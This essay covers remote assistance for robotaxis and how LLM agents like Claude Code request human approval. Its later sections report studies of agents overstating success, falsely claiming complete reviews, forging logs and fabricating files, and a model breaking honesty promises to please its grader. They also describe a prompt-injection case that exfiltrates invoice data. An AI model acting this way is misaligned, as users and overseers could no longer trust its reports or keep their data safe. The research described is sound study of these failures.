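Waymo already tests whether its software rejects unsafe paths. It could also test how the software handles false information by replaying recordings of school buses with flashing lights, giving the software a false "No" each time, and counting how often the car would drive on.

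### How much one "No" should count

Suppose the system estimates a 70% probability that the bus's signals are active. Suppose also that assistants get this question wrong 1% of the time, whether the signals are active or not. Bayes' theorem gives the probability that the signals are active after a "No":

P(active | "No") = (0.7 × 0.01) / (0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.99) ≈ 0.023

Of 1,000 such buses, 700 would have their signals active, and assistants would wrongly say "No" to seven of those. The other 300 would have their signals off, and assistants would correctly say "No" to 297. So seven of the 304 "No" answers would be wrong, which is 2.3%.

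That is a big drop from 70%, but the decision also depends on how bad each mistake would be. If wrongly passing a bus is 100 times as bad as wrongly waiting behind one, the expected loss from passing is 0.023 × 100 = 2.3, and the expected loss from waiting is 0.977 × 1, or about 1, so the car should wait. It should pass only when the probability that the signals are active is below 1 in 101, or about 1%.

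In this example the car would have to wait after either answer, so asking one assistant wastes time. The car should either get more evidence or wait for the bus to leave.

The result depends on assumptions that were all invented for this example. One "No" would be enough if the system's initial estimate had been that the signals were probably off. It would also be enough if assistants made this mistake less than about 0.4% of the time, or if wrongly passing were less than 42 times as bad as wrongly waiting.

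A ratio of 100 is probably too low for a school bus. Suppose that waiting wastes one minute and that one wrongful pass in 10,000 kills a child. At a ratio of 100, the child's life would count as a million minutes, which is less than two years. Counting 60 years of lost life raises the ratio to about 3,000, so the car should pass only if the probability of active signals is below roughly 0.03%.

The most important error rate here is how often assistants say "No" when the signals are on. As with approvals, an overall accuracy score can hide it.

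### A second answer

A second assistant could settle the matter. If two people answer independently and both say "No", the probability that the signals are active falls to:

(0.7 × 0.01²) / (0.7 × 0.01² + 0.3 × 0.99²) ≈ 0.00024

This is 0.024%, low enough for the car to pass at a cost ratio of 100 and just low enough at 3,000. The extra work is modest because the car needs a second opinion only after a "No", about 30% of the time in this example. After a "Yes", it stays where it is.

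But two people looking at the same video don't make independent mistakes. If glare hides the stop arms from one assistant, it will probably hide them from the other. Suppose half of the assistants' mistakes come from a misleading picture that would fool anyone, and the other half are individual slips. Both assistants would then miss active signals about 0.5% of the time, instead of 0.01%. After two "No" answers, the signals would still have a 1.2% chance of being active, and the car should keep waiting even at a ratio of 100. At that ratio, two answers are enough only if fewer than about two-fifths of mistakes are shared.

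The other traffic in Austin could have led two assistants to make the same mistake. Four cars passed the bus before the assistant answered, and someone who saw them on the video might reasonably have taken them as a sign that the signals were off. A second assistant would have seen the same cars. The NTSB hasn't said whether the traffic influenced the answer.

Different evidence would therefore help more than a second person checking the same video. The second assistant could see video from another camera or a later moment, without being told the first answer. Koopman points out that tracking apps show where school buses are, and suggests that Waymo could have used them to avoid the buses. The same data could help check an answer. If a tracker shows that a bus on its morning route has just halted at a scheduled stop, a "No" becomes much less plausible, however clear the video seems.

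Waiting also has little downside and gives the car more evidence. A loading bus soon pulls away, and then the question no longer matters. If the bus is still there after several minutes with nobody getting on, it is more likely to be parked, and the car can ask again.

### A red light in San Francisco

A Waymo incident from January 2024 looks similar. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2024) reproduces Waymo's filing with the regulator. A Waymo car stopped at a red light in San Francisco, then started forward while the light was still red. As it entered the junction, it detected a moped coming from the side and braked. The rider also braked, fell on the wet road and slid to a stop in front of the stationary car without touching it. Waymo reported no injuries.

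The crash report doesn't mention remote assistance. But according to a news article, *Waymo denies using remote drivers after Senate testimony goes viral*, Waymo blamed an incorrect prompt from a remote assistant when one of its cars ran a red light in 2024. Koopman's *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* also refers to a reported mishap in which a remote assistant had told a car the colour of a traffic light. The three accounts probably describe the same event, but none gives enough detail to be certain.

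If they are, the car acted on the wrong colour but still reacted to the moped, which is broadly consistent with the table. The onboard system could detect a vehicle in its way, but it accepted the colour of the light without checking it. The car braked in time to avoid a collision but too late to keep the rider from falling.

The case also suggests that wrong answers can be missing from the public record. Waymo's report lists the car as driving itself with no operator, which is correct under the definitions but leaves out the assistant. The Austin incident, which involved no crash, came to light because the school bus had cameras that record vehicles passing its stop arms. Koopman thinks these cameras are the main reason so many of the reports come from Austin. Where there are no such cameras, wrong answers may go unnoticed outside the company.

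### Tesla's crashes under remote driving

When a person steers the car remotely, the onboard system has to judge a stream of commands instead of a single answer. Tesla's crash reports give some idea of how well this has worked.

Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) describes three crashes by remote operators. In July 2025, a Tesla in Austin would not move forward, so the safety monitor requested help. A remote operator took over, accelerated, turned left, mounted the kerb and hit a metal fence at 8 mph. In January 2026, another operator drove into a construction barricade at 9 mph. In May 2026, an operator trying to get a car out of a dead-end street in Houston drove onto a grassy slope and hit a hidden tree stump at 2 mph, causing only minor damage. The two earlier crashes happened with a safety monitor on board and no passengers, according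 to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*.

By late November the count had risen to five, according to *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter critical of Tesla. In at least four of the five cases, the car had stopped or couldn't proceed before the operator took over. More than 2,700 crash reports from Waymo and Zoox describe no case of a remote operator driving at the time of a crash. This is expected, since neither company uses remote driving, and it doesn't show whether any crashes followed wrong advice.

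Every remote intervention in Tesla's crash reports ended in a collision, as Electrek observes, because the reports cover only collisions. Tesla doesn't disclose how often its operators drive the cars, so five crashes could come from 50 sessions or 50,000.

The cars in these crashes were travelling below the 10 mph limit of Tesla's safety envelope. The low speed probably kept the damage small, but the envelope didn't keep the cars from hitting the fence and the barricade. A path check should detect solid objects like these, though it could miss a hidden stump. Tesla hasn't said whether its software can brake against an operator's command, or whether it tried to in these crashes. When Tesla left Markey's question about such crashes unanswered in March 2026, at least two had already happened.

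### Advice or control

Waymo describes remote assistance as "advice, not control" because the system can reject what an assistant says. TÜV SÜD's 2025 audit also considered whether the assistants' work counted as remote assistance or remote driving. The Autopian's *A Lot of the Reactions to Waymo AVs Using Human Intervention* argues, like Waymo, that the assistants are not driving the cars, wherever they work.

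Koopman thinks remote assistants are in a real sense drivers, even though they have no steering wheel. At the Senate hearing in February 2026, Waymo said that its vehicle was always in charge of the driving task. Koopman replies that being in charge of a task is different from performing all of it, and that someone who tells a car the colour of a traffic light is doing part of a driver's job. Waymo also described the assistant's information as just one additional input. Koopman answers that the same is true of the accelerator pedal, because a computer in modern cars combines the pedal's position with other data to set how much power goes to the wheels.

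The pedal comparison is unfair to Waymo when the assistant suggests a path. A car that waits for a cyclist before following a suggestion uses its own judgement, whereas a car normally obeys its accelerator. But the comparison works well for the question in Austin, because the car had no good way to test the "No", so being able to reject the answer made little difference. Waymo's phrase therefore describes path suggestions much better than questions like the one in Austin.

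Koopman also suggests that a Waymo car arguably drops to level 2 automation for a few tens of seconds while it asks for help, then returns to level 4. This seems less convincing, because level 2 requires a human to supervise the driving constantly and be ready to step in. Calling Waymo's assistants level 2 drivers would make them responsible for supervision they have no means to provide.

The J3016 definition supports Waymo's position, since "No" is information and the system performed the whole manoeuvre. But the definition settles only who drove, and Senator Markey's worry is closer to who decided to pass the bus. His office argues that the Austin case casts doubt on the assurance that cars ignore dangerous advice, and that assistants have significant power over the cars. The second point is right, at least for answers that a car can't test. On the first, the Austin case doesn't show that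 a Waymo car would follow a path into an obstacle, which is the danger that Waymo's promise most clearly covers. It does count heavily against broader wording such as Zoox's, because a car can reject guidance that conflicts with reality only if it can detect the conflict.

In *What's the Deal with Robotaxi Remote Assistants?*, Koopman explains that he and the journalist Junko Yoshida accept that overseas staff aren't steering robotaxis through American streets, but insist that deciding whether a car may pass a school bus gives those staff a role in safety. For Koopman, the important question is whether the car and the assistant are acceptably safe together. To answer it, Waymo would have to publish how often its assistants are wrong about things like a red light or a stop arm, and how often its cars drive on after a wrong answer.

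## How a question can mislead the person answering

A remote assistant can look carefully, answer honestly and still misdirect the car if the question is ambiguous or the screen leaves something out. Usually the cause is a design flaw, such as an unclear prompt or an unhelpful camera angle, and nobody gains from the mistake.

A question can also have misleading wording because that wording wins more approvals. Salespeople learn which phrases close a sale, and training could give software similar habits, whether or not the software has anything like an intention. This is harder to fix than an unclear prompt, which an engineer can rewrite once. If training rewards approval, a new misleading phrase may replace each one the engineer removes.

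The known problems with robotaxis' questions look like design flaws. Nothing in the companies' letters, the crash reports or the federal investigations shows a robotaxi framing questions strategically.

### Two questions in one

The prompt in the Austin school bus case, "is this a school bus with active signals?", combines two questions, whether the vehicle is a school bus and whether its signals are on. "Yes" clearly answers both. But "No" is correct for a school bus with its signals off, a delivery van, and an ambulance with its lights flashing, and a car shouldn't treat all three the same way.

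The word "active" is also vague. American school buses usually have amber lights that flash before a stop and red ones that flash during it, and the bus in Austin also had two stop arms. The assistant has to decide which of these count as active.

Combining the questions can also hide a disagreement. Suppose the software is 99% sure that the vehicle is a school bus and unsure only about its lights. If an assistant mistakes the bus for something else, the answer to a separate question about the type of vehicle would contradict the software, and the car could treat that as a warning. The answer to the combined question would just be "No", which is also what the assistant would say if the lights were off.

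The NTSB hasn't said whether the wording contributed. It may not have affected the assistant, since the right answer that morning was "Yes" on any reading. The ambiguity matters more for what the car could infer from the reply.

### Leading questions, frames and defaults

A question's wording can change what people believe they saw. In *Reconstruction of Automobile Destruction* (1974), the psychologists Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer showed 45 students seven short films of traffic accidents and asked how fast the cars had been going. Students whose question used the words "smashed into" estimated about 41 mph on average, compared with 34 mph for "hit" and 32 mph for "contacted".

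In a second experiment, 150 students watched a film of an accident. A week later, Loftus and Palmer asked them whether they had seen any broken glass, although the film showed none. Of the 50 students whose earlier question about speed used the word "smashed", 16 said yes, compared with 7 of the 50 whose question used "hit" and 6 of the 50 who were not asked about speed.

These students relied on memory, and speed is hard to judge from a film. A remote assistant has live video and can rewind it, so a single word probably has less influence on whether they see a closed lane in daylight. It would have more influence in fog or glare. A leading question doesn't explain the mistake in Austin, though, because "is this a school bus with active signals?" would, if anything, lead the assistant to answer "Yes".

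Even when people understand the facts, their choice can depend on how the options are described. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600 people. When one programme was described as saving 200 people for certain, 72% preferred it to a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. Another group saw the same options described in terms of deaths, and only 22% chose the same programme when told that 400 people would die under it.

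This result applies better to approvals than to questions of fact. A remote assistant deciding whether a manoeuvre is worth the risk might react differently to "97% chance of getting through" than to "3% chance of blocking the tram", but neither phrase should change their view of which lane a row of cones closes.

A default can influence an answer just as much. In *Do Defaults Save Lives?* (2003), Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked people whether they would be organ donors. When people had to opt in, 42% agreed to donate, but when they had to opt out, 82% remained donors. A plan that a car sends for approval, as at May Mobility and Motional, works somewhat like a default, since approving it is the easiest response.

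### The car's view of the street

Waymo describes the three-dimensional scene on the assistant's screen as a representation of what the car perceives. The scene helps the assistant understand why the car sent the question, but it also reproduces the car's mistakes. If the software has missed a cyclist, the scene will omit the cyclist too, and an assistant who checks the plan against the scene alone won't catch the error.

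The live video is better evidence because it doesn't depend on the software recognizing anything. But a clean drawing is quicker to read than several video feeds, so an assistant in a hurry may rely on the drawing. The boxes that helped volunteers in the fog experiment carry a similar risk, because they draw attention to the road users the software has detected, and perhaps away from those it hasn't.

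Somebody also has to choose which cameras the remote assistant sees first. Showing every feed at once can overload people, but showing only the front camera with a question about the road ahead makes it easy to miss something beside the car.

### The question Cruise's car didn't ask

The most serious flaw is not asking a question at all. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, then a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped. Less than a tenth of a second later, it started moving again to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with severe injuries.

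Exponent, an engineering consultancy, investigated the crash for Cruise, which filed the technical review with California's Public Utilities Commission (Cruise, 2024). The review attributes the second movement mainly to an error about where the car had hit her. The lidar sensors couldn't detect most of her body just before the impact, and the collision software wrongly placed her at the side of the car. The software would have made an emergency stop for a frontal impact, but because it registered a side impact, it directed the car to pull over to the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, but because of a map error, the software didn't accept its position.

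This was a design decision as well as a sensing error. According to NHTSA's recall notice, the software's response to a collision depended on details such as the location of the impact. Exponent found that the software's trouble classifying the pedestrian did not contribute to the car's second movement, because the software treated every object that wasn't a vehicle as a possible pedestrian. The system had therefore registered a collision that might involve a person, but its rules still allowed the car to move without asking anyone.

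The car started moving 1.83 seconds after the impact, before remote staff in Arizona had connected to it. They connected within about five seconds and, according to Koopman's *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024), could see from the video that the car had hit a pedestrian. The car finally stopped after 8.8 seconds because its wheels were turning abnormally. Koopman says the car failed to request remote help in time and argues that a brief wait would have been justified, despite public pressure on Cruise to keep its cars from blocking traffic. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) adds that waiting for remote confirmation could have prevented the dragging entirely.

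The ask-or-act rule strongly supports waiting here. Suppose the wait delays the car and 20 other drivers by ten seconds each, for a total of 210 seconds. If dragging someone counts as the loss of even one year, waiting is worthwhile as long as it prevents one such case in about 150,000 collisions. But a car can apply the rule only if its software allows for the possibility that it is wrong, and Exponent describes the car as having mistakenly determined that the collision was a side impact, not as having been uncertain.

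A question would have helped only if the assistant had looked at the right evidence. The pedestrian's feet and lower legs were visible throughout on a camera on the left side of the car, but the system wasn't tracking her, so a drawing of tracked objects would have shown nobody under the car. An assistant asked "Is the lane ahead clear?" might have checked the front camera and truthfully answered yes.

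The car's recordings were incomplete too. Within seconds of the crash, it sent the operations centre a three-second clip of the collision, and about three minutes after the crash it sent a 14-second clip. Neither showed the dragging. Cruise first classed the crash as minor and didn't raise it to the most serious level until 11:31 pm, two hours after it happened. Koopman says the first classification is unexplained, so the clips may not have been the reason. But anyone who relied on them would have missed the dragging, which was the worst part of the crash.

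### Choosing true evidence

Cruise's staff later chose what to show reporters. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which investigated for Cruise and General Motors, found that the video they showed stopped just before the robotaxi hit the pedestrian. The video accurately showed that the Nissan had hit her first, but it left out the robotaxi hitting and dragging her.

What Cruise staff chose to show regulators is more disputed. According to the law firm's report, they played or tried to play the full video, but connection problems probably interfered in three meetings, and they didn't mention the dragging aloud. More than 100 employees knew about it by then. The California Assembly Transportation Committee repeats the claim that Cruise paused the video before the dragging. The law firm couldn't establish which version the DMV saw, and its clients had an interest in the more innocent explanation.

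*Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), by the economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow, calculates how much an asker can gain by choosing the evidence without lying. Its example is a prosecutor who wants convictions and a judge who wants the right verdict. The same calculation applies to requests for approval.

Suppose 30% of an asker's proposed actions are safe, and the answerer approves an action only if it is at least 50% likely to be safe. The answerer will refuse every action if they have no further evidence, and will approve the safe 30% if they have complete evidence.

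Now suppose the asker can choose which test to run but must always report the result truthfully. Out of 100 actions, the asker's best test passes all 30 safe ones and 30 of the 70 unsafe ones. An action that passes is therefore exactly 50% likely to be safe. The answerer approves all 60, even if they know how the test works.

No choice of test can do better. Let μ be the share of actions that are safe, t the answerer's threshold and A the share of actions approved. At least a fraction t of the approved actions must be safe, so tA can't be larger than μ, which means:

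A ≤ μ / t

With μ = 0.3 and t = 0.5, the ceiling is 60%. The table shows how a stricter threshold lowers it.

| Minimum chance of safety for approval | Highest approval rate | Unsafe actions approved, per 100 proposed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 30 |
| 75% | 40% | 10 |
| 90% | 33% | 3.3 |
| 99% | 30.3% | 0.3 |

A 50% threshold means the answerer considers approving an unsafe action as bad as approving a safe one is good. The 30 good approvals and 30 bad ones therefore cancel out, so the answerer does no better than by refusing everything, and all the benefit of the truthful evidence goes to the asker.

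A strict threshold gives less protection when most proposals are safe, as they probably are in a working system. If 98% are safe and the threshold is 90%, the answerer will approve everything without evidence, so the asker does best by revealing nothing useful. Even at a threshold of 99%, the asker can get about half of the unsafe actions approved. Out of 10,000 actions, 200 are unsafe, and about 99 of those can be approved along with the 9,800 safe ones before the safe share of approvals drops below 99%.

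The ceiling holds only if the answerer knows how the asker chose the evidence. Someone who mistakes a lenient test for a thorough one may approve far more. The ceiling also assumes the asker never makes a false statement, which is a poor assumption for LLM agents.

### Why LLM agents raise the stakes

Robotaxis send requests of a few known types, so engineers can check the wording before any car uses it. An LLM agent writes each clarifying question from scratch, along with a summary of its work that includes only a few facts from what may be hundreds of steps. A permission prompt depends less on the agent's wording and choice of facts because the harness displays the proposed action, but the user may still rely on the agent's account of why the action is needed.

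Training could also bias the wording of an agent's questions. Developers often use reinforcement learning, which makes outputs more likely if they earn a high score. If the score depends on a user's approval or on how successful the work appears, training can unintentionally favour questions and reports that make a good impression, even if they are inaccurate.

A request can mislead even when every word of it is true. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user tells an agent to send an auditor "summary totals only". Instructions planted in a supplier's note cause the agent to copy the raw invoice data into a file, and several steps later the agent asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so nothing in the request reveals the problem. The request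 serves the aim of whoever planted the instructions.

Hossain and colleagues tested how the contents of a request affect people's decisions. They divided 80 volunteers among four versions of the approval screen and gave each person 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
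| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts as the log version, organized around the action's effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from adding information. The further benefit of organizing it is uncertain, because the adjusted estimate ranges from about 20 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more. Half of the requests were unsafe, which is probably far more than in ordinary use, so real users may be less alert. The researchers also chose what each screen showed, so the experiment doesn't show what an agent would leave out if it chose. But people given a short, accurate request can approve more than half of the unsafe actions, as the experiment found.

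### Agents' reports on their own work

Users often rely on an agent's report when deciding whether to accept its work. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 reports from real programming sessions against records of what the agents did. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 reports (37%).

Of 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after users challenged them, about 69% overstated success. In one case, an agent changed some code and reported that the change would create a database's missing tables. The user restarted the server and got the same errors, because the agent's code was discarding every database command. Dealing with a challenged claim took an average of 4.3 further user turns.

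Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled test in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*. They asked 12 models to review a set of files for jobs such as a security audit, and to report how they had scoped the review. In 774 of the 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file completely unread. Of the reports from those 774 runs, 409 falsely claimed a full review and 213 didn't mention the gap, so 80% were misleading. The other 152 disclosed it.

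The test was lenient, since reading a single distinctive line counted as opening a file, and all the files fitted within the models' text limits. Agents that wrongly claimed a complete review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had opened every file.

Leaving out the gap resembles the selection of evidence in the persuasion model, but claiming to have read an unread file is false, and the ceiling of μ/t does not protect an answerer who believes false claims. Smyth and colleagues deliberately draw no conclusion about intent, and their results fit careless record-keeping as well as training that rewards the appearance of success. The study covers final reports, not requests for approval, but a user asked "The review is complete. Shall I release the software?" would be relying on the same kind of claim.

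An agent can also give an inaccurate report instead of asking a question. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, gave 11 models tasks with obstacles such as broken tools. Asking the user would often have been sensible, but the agents typically guessed results, substituted other sources or fabricated files. As in the Cruise crash, the human never received the question that mattered. Changing the instructions reduced this behavior only slightly.

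Such behaviour also occurs outside experiments. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) catalogues 86 incidents in which agents claimed actions without evidence and 53 in which they forged evidence, such as fake terminal logs. The catalogue doesn't show how common these failures are.

### Training that rewards pleasing a grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studied whether reinforcement learning makes a model's behaviour depend on what it believes its grader rewards. The grader is the automated process that scores the model's outputs. The study used copies of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of training, before any safety training.

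The researchers trained two versions of each copy on invented documents. In one version's documents, the grader rewarded finishing tasks while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty. The other version's documents reversed these preferences. Both versions then faced a programming task they could complete only by breaking a promise of honesty to a supervisor.

The late copy broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents had said the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time when they had said it rewarded honesty. The early copy's figures were 40% and 24%. The late copy's honesty therefore depended much more on its beliefs about the grader than the early copy's did.

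This supports the worry about approval only indirectly. If a model learned in training that user approval earns reward, it might come to ask questions that favour approval over accuracy. But Højmark and colleagues didn't test requests for approval, and the copies of o3 they used weren't the version OpenAI released. The 9% figure also suggests that the problem isn't approval-seeking in general, since a model may behave honestly because it believes its grader rewards honesty.

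### How persuasive a model can be

A model whose training favoured approval would also need some ability to change people's minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured this ability in 18,978 conversations, most of them about British policy issues. AI systems moved people's opinions 4.6 points further on a 100-point agreement scale than elite debaters did.

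The advantage seems to come from the amount of information the AI systems gave. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People were also poor at noticing false claims. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and messages of about 55 words, it did no better than debaters with extra coaching.

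The results also extended to behaviour. People who could donate part of a £1 bonus to charity gave about 15 pence more after talking to an AI than after talking to a professional fundraiser. The effects faded over the following months, but that would do little to protect a user asked for an approval, because the persuasion has to last only until they click "allow".

Hackenburg and colleagues told the models to persuade, and the policy conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. They didn't test whether a model would try to persuade someone while doing an ordinary task, or whether it could talk a programmer into approving a harmful command that the programmer could inspect. A permission prompt gives the model much less space than those conversations, and the experiment with shorter, slower messages suggests this would reduce its advantage. Some influence would remain, since the coached debaters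 still moved opinions by almost 10 points.

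## How LLM agents ask humans today

An LLM agent may need its user's permission to do something, an explanation of what the user wants, or help with an obstacle. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, handles each kind of request differently. Anthropic documents how these requests work and has published figures on how people answer them.

### Permission to act

Suppose a programmer asks Claude Code to tidy up a project, and the model proposes a command to delete a folder of old test results. The harness checks the command against its rules before running it. According to Anthropic, a rule can forbid a command or require the harness to ask first, even if the user has switched off most other prompts. Other rules allow certain commands in advance. If no rule covers the command and the session is in Manual mode, the programmer sees a permission prompt.

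The programmer can allow the command, allow it and skip the prompt for matching commands in future, or refuse it. According to Anthropic, an application built on Claude Code can also let the user edit the command before it runs or send the model a reason for the refusal.

If the programmer is away, the agent waits. An application can save the session, shut down and resume when the answer arrives. In an automated run with nobody to ask, Manual mode blocks any command that would have needed approval. A missing answer never counts as permission, so a job can be left unfinished.

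Some answers cover much more than the question. A prompt for permission to run a shell command (a text instruction to the operating system) can include the option "Yes, and switch to auto mode". Choosing it allows the command and leaves most later decisions to an automatic classifier, so the user can answer hundreds of future questions with one click.

Claude Code can also write a plan and ask for approval before it changes any files. Shift+Tab normally switches between permission modes, but Anthropic warns that pressing it while the approval prompt is open approves the plan. Someone who uses the shortcut out of habit could approve a plan by accident.

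### Clarifying questions

When a task allows several reasonable approaches, the model can call a tool named AskUserQuestion. It writes one to four questions, each with two to four options. For example, a question might be whether to build one version of a mobile app for all phones or a separate version for each type. The user picks one option, or several if the question allows it. Applications can also let the user type an answer in an "Other" box, or dismiss the questions and write a general reply.

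A typed answer avoids the main weakness of a robotaxi's fixed list. But subagents, the helper agents that Claude Code starts for parts of a job, can't use the tool. A subagent with ambiguous instructions has to guess or mention the ambiguity when it reports back to the main agent.

Developers have struggled with what an agent should do when nobody answers its question. In mid-2026, Anthropic released a version of Claude Code that carried on by itself if a question went unanswered for long enough. Thariq, the Anthropic developer who built the question-asking tool and made the change, explained on the forum Hacker News that questions had been blocking long jobs unexpectedly. After complaints, Thariq apologised and wrote that the change should have been opt-in and listed in the release notes. Some users had come to treat the tool as a safety gate, though Thariq had not really intended it as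 one.

Anthropic then changed the default, so questions now wait unless the user chooses a time limit. Tsukuboshi (2026), in *I investigated the automatic continuation setting (askUserQuestionTimeout)*, points out that waiting stops work whenever the user steps away.

Other coding agents have had similar trouble. In *Codex Auto-Answers Questions?*, Mercer (2026) describes how questions from OpenAI's Codex can resolve automatically after 60 seconds, and argues that "silence should never become consent" for permissions or destructive decisions. A user of the coding tool Cursor reported in *askTool timeout causes incorrect behavior* that the time limit could expire while they were still typing and delete their answer.

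A time limit makes sense for a question like what colour a button should be, where a wrong guess is easy to undo, but much less sense for a question like which of two databases to delete. Users who turn on Claude Code's time limit can't know which kind of question will come up while they are away.

### Reports of being blocked

An agent that needs a password or a login has no list of options to offer. In Claude Code, the model can end its turn with a message about the problem and wait for the user's next instruction. If the user doesn't reply, the work doesn't continue.

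OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, has a separate type of request for steps that only a human can perform, such as signing in to a website. Before asking, the agent must try any recovery its permissions allow and finish work that doesn't depend on the missing step. A panel then shows the user the reason for the request, the instructions and sometimes a link, while the job waits. The agent asks for secret keys through a masked prompt that keeps them out of the chat and the model's input.

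Finishing the independent work first is sensible because the user may not return for hours. It also makes the request more informative, since the reader knows the agent has already tried the obvious fixes. A robotaxi stuck in a lane, by contrast, rarely has other useful work to do while it waits.

### Questions from outside tools

Sometimes the question comes from a tool instead of the model. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting LLM applications to programs, called servers, that provide outside tools and data. A server that needs something from the user can request it through elicitation, a procedure set out in Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026).

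In the earlier example, the invoice is for Martin, but the address book has two Martins. The model calls an invoicing tool, and the server returns a request for input instead of a result. The request contains a message and a description of a short form, which can include text, numbers, yes-or-no boxes and lists of choices. The user's application displays the form, lets the user review the answers, and repeats the original call with the answers attached. The server then sends the invoice.

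Model Context Protocol's *Multi-round-trip requests* explains that before July 2026, the server had to contact the application in the middle of the call. In the new version, the server can give the application a token that records where the job stopped, and the application returns the token with the answers. This works well when answers are slow, because the server doesn't have to keep track of the unfinished job.

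The user can accept, decline or cancel. Cancelling covers closing the window and technical failures such as a page that doesn't load, so the server can distinguish a refusal from a missing answer. The server might offer an alternative after a refusal and ask again after a cancellation. The Agent Client Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to the applications where people use them, has the same three responses.

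Forms can also have default answers, which applications that support them should fill in. This saves typing, but if the wrong Martin is already selected, a user who clicks "Submit" without looking will send the invoice to the wrong person. The organ donor study suggests that many people would leave a default unchanged, although they'd presumably take more care with a large invoice.

MCP forbids servers from using forms to collect passwords or payment details. They must send a link to a web page instead, and the application needs the user's consent before opening it. "Accept" means only that the user agreed to open the link, so the payment or login may still be incomplete. The application must also show which server sent the request, because the text of the question comes from the server's developer.

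### How people answer

Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later reported 97%. Anthropic hasn't said how many prompts or which months either figure covers, so the increase may not mean that people became less careful.

Anthropic argues that such a high approval rate suggests many users approve commands reflexively. As with remote assistants, the rate alone isn't enough to show this. Users do push back on some kinds of question: they rejected 39% of plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Part of the difference arises because someone who rejects a plan stays in planning mode and can tell Claude what to change, so many of those rejections are probably requests for a better draft.

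People's settings are stronger evidence that they find the prompts a nuisance. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands in advance. Many of these rules allow any program in a language such as Python to run, which in practice permits almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with nearly all permission checks switched off.

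People also supervise agents differently as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users with fewer than 50 sessions automatically approved every action about 20% of the time, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it next stops.

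Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching the work and intervening when necessary. That seems plausible, but people who stay for 750 sessions may have differed from other users from the start. An agent that runs without prompts also gives its user more opportunities to interrupt, while a user who approves each command can object at the prompt.

Claude Code stopped for clarification more often than users interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. The table gives its most common reasons for stopping, from a sample of 500,000 completed turns.

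| Reason for stopping | Share of stops |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request missing passwords or access | 12% |
| To get approval or confirmation before acting | 11% |

Almost half of the stops therefore concerned what the user wanted. The percentages are approximate because Claude itself sorted the stops into these groups, and Anthropic couldn't read the underlying sessions for privacy reasons. They also don't measure how many of the questions were useful or how often the agent should have asked and didn't.

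In a separate sample of nearly a million tool calls from other companies' software, only 0.8% appeared irreversible. If Claude Code's actions are similar, a careful user could approve most of them.

### Sandboxes and classifiers

A sandbox reduces the need for permission prompts by limiting what a command can reach. For example, it can block network access so a bad command can't send files to a stranger. But sandboxes take effort to set up, and they interfere with tasks that need the network or other parts of the computer.

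In auto mode, Claude Code uses a separate model, called a classifier, to decide whether an action may run. Users can combine auto mode with a sandbox. Anthropic began making auto mode the default for individual and team subscribers on 14 August 2026. It is now the default on every plan for interactive sessions in the terminal and the code editor VS Code, except where an organization has special settings for health data.

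Reading files and editing them within the project usually requires no review. Most other actions go to the classifier, which had two stages in the version Anthropic described in its engineering post. The first stage gave a quick yes-or-no verdict and erred on the side of blocking. If it flagged an action, the second stage reasoned about it at greater length and made the final decision.

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations, which could mislead the classifier, and the results of tool calls, because a web page or file could contain planted instructions. A human who reads the agent's summary before approving a command can still be misled by it.

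The table shows how often each version made mistakes in Anthropic's tests.

| Version | Harmless actions blocked, of 10,000 real actions | Overeager actions missed, of 52 real cases | Data leaks missed, of 1,000 synthetic cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

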